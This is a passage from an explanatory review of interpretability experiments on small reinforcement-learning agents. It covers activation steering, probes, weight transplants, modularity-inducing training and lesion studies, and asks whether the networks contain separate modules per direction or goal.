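| passed through phase 2 | 79 | +0.111 | +0.176 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The mixture of algorithms that the researchers proposed for α < 1 does not predict this order. A network that never learned the corner policy had no phase 2 subroutine to keep, but its Right and Down states were more resistant.

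Networks that enter phase 3 sooner spend longer in it, and the steering asymmetry grows during that time. This could explain part of the difference at the end, but not the gap of 0.08 that already exists at the start of phase 3. The researchers compared susceptibilities after equal time in phase 3, but do not report the same comparison for steering.

They also did not assign networks to skip phase 2. Whatever made some networks skip it may also have made them more asymmetrical, so the result does not show that passing through phase 2 reduces resistance. But the result does remove one of the main reasons to interpret resistance at α < 1 as a sign of an inherited module. This objection does not affect the spontaneous asymmetry at α = 1, where there is no phase 2.

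### What Elliott and colleagues make of the results

Elliott and colleagues conclude that the susceptibilities reveal a "functionally meaningful" structure, because steering and direction-conditioned regret agree with them. This is reasonable early in the optimal phase. At α = 1, the labels predict which activations are harder to redirect, and the training data do not favour any direction that could explain the match. The agreement supports a real asymmetry inside the network, but it is weaker evidence that the asymmetry consists of separate algorithms.

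To explain the later results, they suggest that the asymmetry has several independent dimensions. Steering would then detect one that does not shrink during the optimal phase, while susceptibilities and direction-conditioned regret would detect others that do. They acknowledge that their methods cannot test this idea and that they have no framework for predicting which measures should change together. Without such a framework, almost any pattern of agreement and disagreement among the measures would fit their suggestion.

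Besides the unresolved question of what the early clusters are, they list two observations as unexplained. They do not know why Right and Down resist steering when the susceptibilities do not single them out. And they leave open three accounts of what happens during phase 3:

- separate subroutines become equally complex;
- the network reorganises itself without becoming simpler;
- every measure shrinks in proportion until the differences are too small to detect.

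The rank correlations are some evidence against proportional shrinkage. If all the susceptibilities at α = 1 had shrunk by the same factor, their order would have stayed the same and should have matched the order of resistance as well as before. Instead, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.05. This evidence is not decisive, because sampling noise could scramble the order once the differences become very small. Repeating the sampling many times on a few fully trained networks would show whether a stable order remains.

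### Later work

The preprint has one listed version, from 8 May 2026, and appears to have no independent replication or published reply. Researchers have since applied susceptibilities to other systems, including networks that learn from physical measurements (*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, 2026). *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) studies susceptibilities around an explicit program written for a smoothed version of a Turing machine. A researcher who knows the program could check whether the clusters correspond to its actual branches, which isn't possible with the mouse.

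*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) also uses a gridworld, but studies how to make an agent prefer one of two routes to the same goal after training. It doesn't compare how strongly different directions resist steering, but it does specify whether each intervention comes before or after a ReLU, which Elliott and colleagues leave unclear. If a repeat of the mouse experiment steered FF 2 separately before and after its ReLU, the difference between the two thresholds would show how much the FF 2 result contains beyond the action scores.

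## What do interventions on other agents show?

Steering experiments have not settled whether the mouse on the open grid runs separate algorithms. In other agents, researchers have looked for modules and shared mechanisms by clamping activations, transplanting weights or deleting parts of the network. Those agents differ from the mouse in task, size and training, so the results don't transfer directly. But the results show that a shared mechanism can respond less to one intervention than to another, and that steering can fail for reasons unrelated to modules.

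### One set of channels for four targets

A later project extended the 2023 maze study to an agent with several targets. In the game Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and opens the matching locks to reach a gem. The researchers used a network with five convolutional layers, a third as many as the maze network. It mastered the game after about 800 million training steps.

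The researchers first checked whether each target had its own channels. The agent walked through a T-shaped maze once, and at every step they recorded its activations four times, each time with a different target at the end of the maze. The same channels responded to all four targets, but at different levels. A channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way whichever target was present, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

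If the level identifies the target, shifting the level should redirect the agent. The researchers put the four targets in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks and added the same offset to every activation in a layer. With no offset, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. An offset of +4.8 in the fourth layer sent it to the green key in 94% of trials. The highest rate for the red key with any offset in that layer was 52%, at −5.8.

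The Heist agent was much harder to redirect to the red key than to the green one, although the same channels carry both. The researchers suggest this is because the red key always came last in training. The steering threshold on the open grid measures how hard it is to push the mouse away from its current move, which is slightly different. Still, the Heist agent is an example of one mechanism that responds unequally to pushes in different directions.

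The researchers call the mechanism spatial gating. It works roughly as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, some channels have strongly negative values along the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. In one example, the average activation of channel 18 in the fourth layer is −12.6.
2. When the agent collects a key, the values around that key jump to near zero.
3. The negative region shrinks with each key, and the channel's average rises, reaching −0.8 in the example.
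4. The later layers direct the agent to a target in the region that is still negative.

A positive offset therefore works by making the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The researchers are unsure why a negative offset sends the agent to the red key. The effect also depends on the layer. In the second layer, a *positive* offset of 0.30 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of trials.

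Ablation gave stronger evidence. The researchers set activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze and left the walls as they were. The agent always went to the fourth arm. When they shuffled the targets, it still avoided the zeroed arms. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, whereas in a separate patching test, most of the values that redirected the agent were more extreme than 99.9% of normal ones.

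The ablation also helps interpret the negative values, which the researchers describe both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing future targets. If the values suppressed targets, zeroing them in some arms should have attracted the agent there. The agent stayed away from those arms, which fits the first description better.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to check whether overlapping features had hidden separate channels for each target. Sparse autoencoders re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with few active at once. The new features also responded to several targets at different levels.

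The network seems to work in stages, and it may select a target before finding a route to it. Linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy in the third convolutional layer and 76.8% in the second fully connected layer. Accuracy for the direction of the next move rose from 63.6% to 67.3% between the same layers.

These results don't rule out separate route-finding for each key, because shared channels can still feed separate weights. Most of the results also come from a single training checkpoint, and details of individual channels changed between checkpoints.

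### What does a failed push mean?

*Searching for Goals* reports a failed attempt to steer an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, fights monsters and makes tools. Its network is a transformer, the type used in most language models, with about 5 million weights and a buffer of past observations.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict goals that the agent might be pursuing. They hoped to steer it towards other goals by adding the probes' vectors, but this did not change what it pursued. The probes were accurate, but no better than probes trained on the raw observation.

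There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent has a robust goal-seeking module that resists the push.
- The vector is wrong. A probe finds a direction that predicts the goal, but the later layers may not use that direction.
- The agent has no internal representation of a goal and simply reacts to what it observes.

*Searching for Goals* favours the last explanation, because the activations seemed to contain no more information about goals than the observation did. But an agent can work out its goal from what it observes. If the rule for doing so is simple, a probe on the raw observation will predict the goal too, so the comparison cannot show that the agent doesn't represent its goal.

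The mirrored-cheese vector avoids much of this ambiguity because adding it at s = 1 gives the activations that a real scene would produce. Adding a probe vector may not. In Craftax, an experimenter could copy all the activations from an episode in which the agent hunts cows into one in which it does something else. If the agent then hunted cows, the activations would carry the goal and the problem would be the probe vector. If it didn't, the goal might still be in what the network stores from earlier steps.

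The effect of steering the Heist agent depended heavily on the choice of vector. Steering it towards or away from particular targets, as Mini and colleagues had done with cheese, worked far less well than adding one number to a whole layer. The weak response to targeted steering was therefore not due to a generally robust network.

The effect of steering also depends on its strength. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how reinforcement learning shifts a robot policy's activations, then adds that shift to the original policy. On one set of tasks, adding half the shift raised the success rate from 82.8% to 88.2%, while adding twice the shift lowered it to 73.2%. On another set, half the shift had almost no effect (95.4% to 95.2%), and twice the shift gave the best result, 98.8%. Testing only one strength could therefore have made the method look helpful,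 ineffective or harmful, depending on the strength and the tasks.

Changing weights worked better in the Craftax agent. The researchers retrained copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, and heavily penalised changes to the weights. They transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for it to match the retrained agent under the new reward.

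This shows that a small change to the weights can redirect the agent, but not that it already had a separate module for hunting cows. The penalty encouraged small changes, and the transplanted weights may have strengthened an existing reflex or added something new. *Searching for Goals* calls the evidence inconclusive. It suggests that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, with no general planner that could pursue any goal it was given. A more direct test would be to disable the cow-hunting weights in the original agent and see whether it stopped killing cows but still gathered coal.

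### Two routes from the same square

In the two-route gridworld of *Policy Gradient Steering*, the vector was clearly at fault. The researchers trained a small feedforward network to walk from a start square to a goal, passing either above or below an obstacle. The trained agent took the upper route 43% of the time. The researchers then tried to make it prefer one route without retraining it.

Three of the tested methods build the intervention by contrasting activations from the two routes. Contrastive activation addition subtracts one route's average activation from the other's. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the routes apart and pushes the activation towards the preferred route. COAST fits a filter to each route's activations and combines the two filters.

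| Method | Upper route, when steered up | Lower route, when steered down |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 43% | 57% |
| random vector | 45% | 57% |
| contrastive activation addition | 41% | 52% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| policy gradient vector | 82% | 83% |
| fine-tuning the weights | 86% | 92% |

The contrastive methods did little better than a random vector. Both routes begin at the same square, where the agent receives the same observation and the network produces the same activation h. The contrast at the moment of choice is therefore h − h = 0. Averaging over the whole walk gives a nonzero vector, but the difference comes from squares the agent reaches after choosing a route.

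The policy gradient method asks instead which change in the activation would make the preferred action more probable. Its vector is

v = average of G × ∇_h log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, and ∇_h is the gradient with respect to the activation. Here G is +1 for actions on a successful upper route and −1 for actions on a successful lower route. (The main experiments also subtract the average return from G.)

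As a simple example, suppose the activation consists of the four action scores. At the start square, the policy moves up with probability 0.42, down with 0.54 and right with 0.03. For an upward move, the gradient is 0.58 for the up score, −0.54 for the down score and −0.03 for the right score. For a downward move, it is −0.42, 0.46 and −0.03. The activation is the same in both cases, but subtracting the second gradient from the first gives +1 for up, −1 for down and 0 for right.

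The steered policy moved up from the start square with an average probability of 73%. The comparison slightly favoured the new method because it acted on two layers, while the contrastive methods acted only on the second. But a policy gradient vector on the second layer alone still gave the upper route a probability of 81%, so the extra layer cannot explain the gap. Steering before that layer's ReLU gave 79%.

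The mirrored-cheese vector avoids the problem of a zero contrast because moving the cheese changes the observation. In a diagonal state, contrasting the two correct moves would give a zero contrast, since both moves start from the same observation.

A policy gradient vector is chosen to change the action, whether or not its direction represents a different situation. If it were used instead in the threshold test, a low threshold would show only that the action is sensitive to changes in that direction. *Policy Gradient Steering* also warns that an effect on behaviour does not by itself establish a mechanism.

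The paper's way of setting the strength of a push is closer to a measure of resistance. In some of its comparisons, the researchers choose

s = √(2ε/c)

where ε is the allowed change in the action probabilities, measured as KL divergence, and c is how sharply the probabilities respond to a small push along the vector. With ε = 0.1, a sensitive policy with c = 0.2 gets s = 1, and a less sensitive one with c = 0.05 gets s = 2. A larger s therefore means more resistance to small pushes, though not necessarily a higher threshold, which depends on the whole path to a different move. The researchers use the formula to compare methods fairly and do not use it to look for modules.

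### Networks trained to have modules

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained networks in a way that encourages modules to form. They gave each unit a position on a flat map and penalised each weight w by

log((d − 0.95) × |w| + 1)

where d is the distance between the two units that it connects. Long connections therefore cost more than short ones. The logarithm also makes one large weight cheaper than several small ones. If the distance factor is 1, a weight of 2 costs log 3, about 1.10, while two weights of 1 cost 2 × log 2, about 1.39. During training, the researchers also swapped units' positions to shorten important connections, and later removed the weakest weights.

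The agents had two hidden layers of 32 units and performed three small tasks in MiniGrid, a family of grid environments. In one task, they had to reach the correct key out of two. In the other two, they had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, once on a flat grid and once in three dimensions. Each network received the coordinates of objects relative to the agent instead of an image.

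With a strong enough penalty, the networks developed a separate module for each axis of movement. The modules could become completely independent in the obstacle tasks, but in the key task both still used the input that identified the correct key.

An algorithm found the modules by grouping strongly connected units. It then merged groups to make them more isolated from each other and to match the groups of units whose activations varied together. Soligo and colleagues tested what each module did by either setting all its weights to −50 to disable it or reversing their signs. The table shows the results for one strongly penalised network in the key task over 10,000 episodes.

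| Change | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| vertical module disabled | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| horizontal module disabled | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| vertical module reversed | 99% | 1% | 14% |
| horizontal module reversed | 1% | 99% | 8% |

Disabling either module nearly eliminated movement along its own axis, but the agent still moved along the other. The separation was less complete in a network with a weaker penalty. Disabling its vertical module reduced vertical moves from 50% to 5%, but disabling its horizontal module reduced horizontal moves only from 50% to 28%.

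Part of the effect may come from how the modules were disabled. If a module includes the connections to its own action scores, large negative weights can lower those scores directly. The test clearly shows which moves each module controls, but it shows less about how the module selects between them.

Soligo and colleagues also argue that the remaining modules keep working, because a smaller share of actions ended in failure in the obstacle tasks. This measure overstates performance when episodes become longer. In the three-dimensional network, disabling one module reduced failures per action but also cut the share of successful episodes from 77% to 40%.

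At the penalty where the modules first appeared, average returns fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task.

A network like this could serve as a known positive case for the threshold test, because interventions on the weights have already identified its modules. On the open grid, nobody knows which networks contain modules, so there is nothing to check the steering results against. An experimenter could also vary the penalty. Averaged over the three tasks, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside the module rose from 0.78 at the weakest penalty to 0.95 at the strongest, so a steering measure that detects modules should rise with the penalty too.

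The test would need some changes, however. The MiniGrid modules divide the work by axis, so leftward and rightward moves belong to the same module. Mirrored steering sets those two moves against each other. If the agent switches directly between them, the horizontal and vertical averages would both be about 0.5, no matter how separate the modules were.

An experimenter could instead reflect the target from left to right and measure the scores for up and down. If the two modules shared no inputs or connections, the steering vector would be zero throughout the vertical module, and the up and down scores would not change at any s. This would test separation directly, without assuming that specialised modules resist steering more.

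Testing that assumption would require a module for a single direction. Gradient routing, which Soligo and colleagues cite, might produce one by controlling which weights each set of training examples can change. An experimenter could reserve some weights for Right states and then measure whether those states had a higher threshold.

Soligo and colleagues intervened only on weights and suggested intervening on activations next. Neither they nor Elliott and colleagues report a threshold test on a network with built-in modules, and it is unclear whether anyone else has tried one.

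### Deleting weights and clusters

Weight masks come closest to testing the branching definition. Csordás and colleagues find the weights that a subtask needs by giving every weight in the frozen network a switch and training this mask of switches with a penalty for leaving them on. They note that deleting the selected weights, as they did with their two sums, is a valid test only when the two subtasks share no weights.

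In one study's addition and multiplication task, the weights for multiplication outnumbered those for addition by 3.8 to 1. A feed-forward network that kept only the weights for one operation tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. A recurrent network treated the same way tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled. In the same study's image classifiers, removing certain weights sharply reduced performance on a single class.

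On the open grid, a mask trained on Right states alone could be misleading, because the search might keep only a few weights that always favour left. A safer test would be to train the mask on all the other states and then run the remaining network on Right states. If the mouse failed only in Right states, its behaviour there would depend on weights that it does not need in the other states.

Lesion studies remove groups of units instead of individual weights. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks, such as remembering a direction and then responding towards it or away from it. They found recurring patterns of activity, or motifs, that each carried out one part of a task. For example, tasks that required remembering an angle used the same ring of stable activity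 patterns, with each point on the ring representing a different angle.

When units could only have positive activations, clusters of units implemented these motifs. Removing a cluster impaired the tasks that used its motif. So the modules in these networks correspond to parts of tasks, and one module can serve several tasks. The mouse's network might likewise have modules that don't correspond one-to-one to Right, Left, Up and Down.

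Driscoll and colleagues also ran a test that resembles steering but changes the network's input rather than its activations. In a network trained on two tasks, responding towards a remembered direction and responding away from it, they changed the input that specified the task in steps of 5%. While the network was receiving the direction, its activity moved towards one of two stable states, depending on the task. After that, both tasks used the same ring. A steering experiment could therefore find a sharp switch between two tasks even though they share much of their machinery.

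Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so limited capacity does not explain the sharing. This is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that weight sharing depends more on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they require the same operation. The mouse's four directions have the same inputs and outputs, which is some reason to expect that they share weights too.

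The table applies these interventions to the mouse.

| Intervention | Result that would suggest a module for Right | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| keep only the weights needed for other states | the mouse fails only in Right states | removing weights upset a delicate balance in a shared mechanism |
| remove a cluster of units | the mouse fails only in Right states | Right is the weaker side of a shared mechanism |
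| transplant a few weights from a retrained network | only Right behaviour changes | the new weights added a reflex |
| steer with the mirrored-cheese vector | Right has a higher threshold | a shared mechanism favours moving left |

*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes networks of 256 neurons that communicate in pulses. The researchers disabled one cluster of neurons at a time, by setting its outgoing weights to zero, to test whether a task needs that cluster. They also tested each cluster as the only active one to see whether it is enough by itself. They found that a shared cluster's role in the same task could differ considerably between two input channels. If a lesion affects one side of the cheese more than the other, the cause could be a similarly unequal dependence on a cluster.
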